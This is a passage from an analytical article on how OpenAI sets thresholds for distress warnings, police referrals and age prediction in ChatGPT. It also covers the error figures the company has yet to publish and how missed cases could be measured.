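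These objections apply less to measures short of calling the police. OpenAI may notify parents with linked accounts when its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, and in April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on violence. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken police visit, so warnings can have a much lower threshold. For the same reason, the case for lowering the threshold is stronger for human review and offers of support than for police referral.

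Outsiders may eventually be better able to judge OpenAI's choices. In April, Solomon announced that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of the company's protocols and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

### Age prediction and the protective default

Some uncertain decisions never reach a reviewer. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, as it faced lawsuits over harm to young people. A system uses signals such as behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18, and moves those it judges to be under 18 to the teen version. Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) reports that adults placed there by mistake can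 confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

If such a system applies the teen version whenever it is unsure, it is abstaining with a protective default. If treating a teenager as an adult is nine times as bad as the reverse, the threshold should be a 10% probability that the user is under 18, and nine in ten users just above it would be adults. A low threshold is easier to justify here than for police referral because an adult wrongly given the teen version can reverse the mistake.

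Adults still have to give a verification company proof of their age to reverse the default. The default also becomes more burdensome as the restrictions grow. Under rules announced in October, teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. An adult locksmith placed in the teen version would lose useful answers until she proved her age.

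Corrections are also a biased sample of the system's errors. Adults misclassified as minors have a reason to report the mistake, but teenagers given the adult version usually do not. A company that monitored only successful age checks would count some false alarms but no misses. To measure both, the company would need to test the system on users whose ages it had confirmed independently.

### Which figures are missing

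OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not specified which metrics the reports will include. The table lists figures that would help outsiders judge the thresholds discussed here.

| Figure | What is public |
|---|---|
| Share of known abuse images missed, by group | OpenAI's results, but no model cards from other developers |
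| Accounts flagged, reviewed, investigated and referred | OpenAI's total referrals for one quarter |
| Time from flag to referral | News reports on individual cases |
| What police found after each referral | News reports on individual cases |
| Later violence by users whose cases reviewers did not refer | The Tumbler Ridge case |
| Teenagers treated as adults, and adults as teenagers | No commitment to include error rates in the first report |

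Each count also needs a defined unit. In its child-safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI explains that it may submit several reports to NCMEC about the same user or the same piece of content. The number of reports can therefore rise even if the number of offenders does not.

For planned attacks, a random audit of cleared conversations is hardly practical. If one user in a million were planning an attack, auditors would have to read the conversations of about three million randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one who was. This would also invade the privacy of millions of people. Following up accounts that reviewers dismissed or banned would be far more efficient, because those accounts are likely to include a higher share of dangerous users, but it would not reveal threats that the automated system never flagged.

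Companies could find missed cases by working backwards from known attacks, much as screening programmes use interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Whenever police establish that an attacker used a chatbot, the company could disclose whether its system flagged the account and at which stage the case stopped. Some attackers will never have mentioned violence to the chatbot, just as some interval cancers were not visible at screening. The remaining attacks would show whether companies most need better detection, better review or a lower referral threshold.
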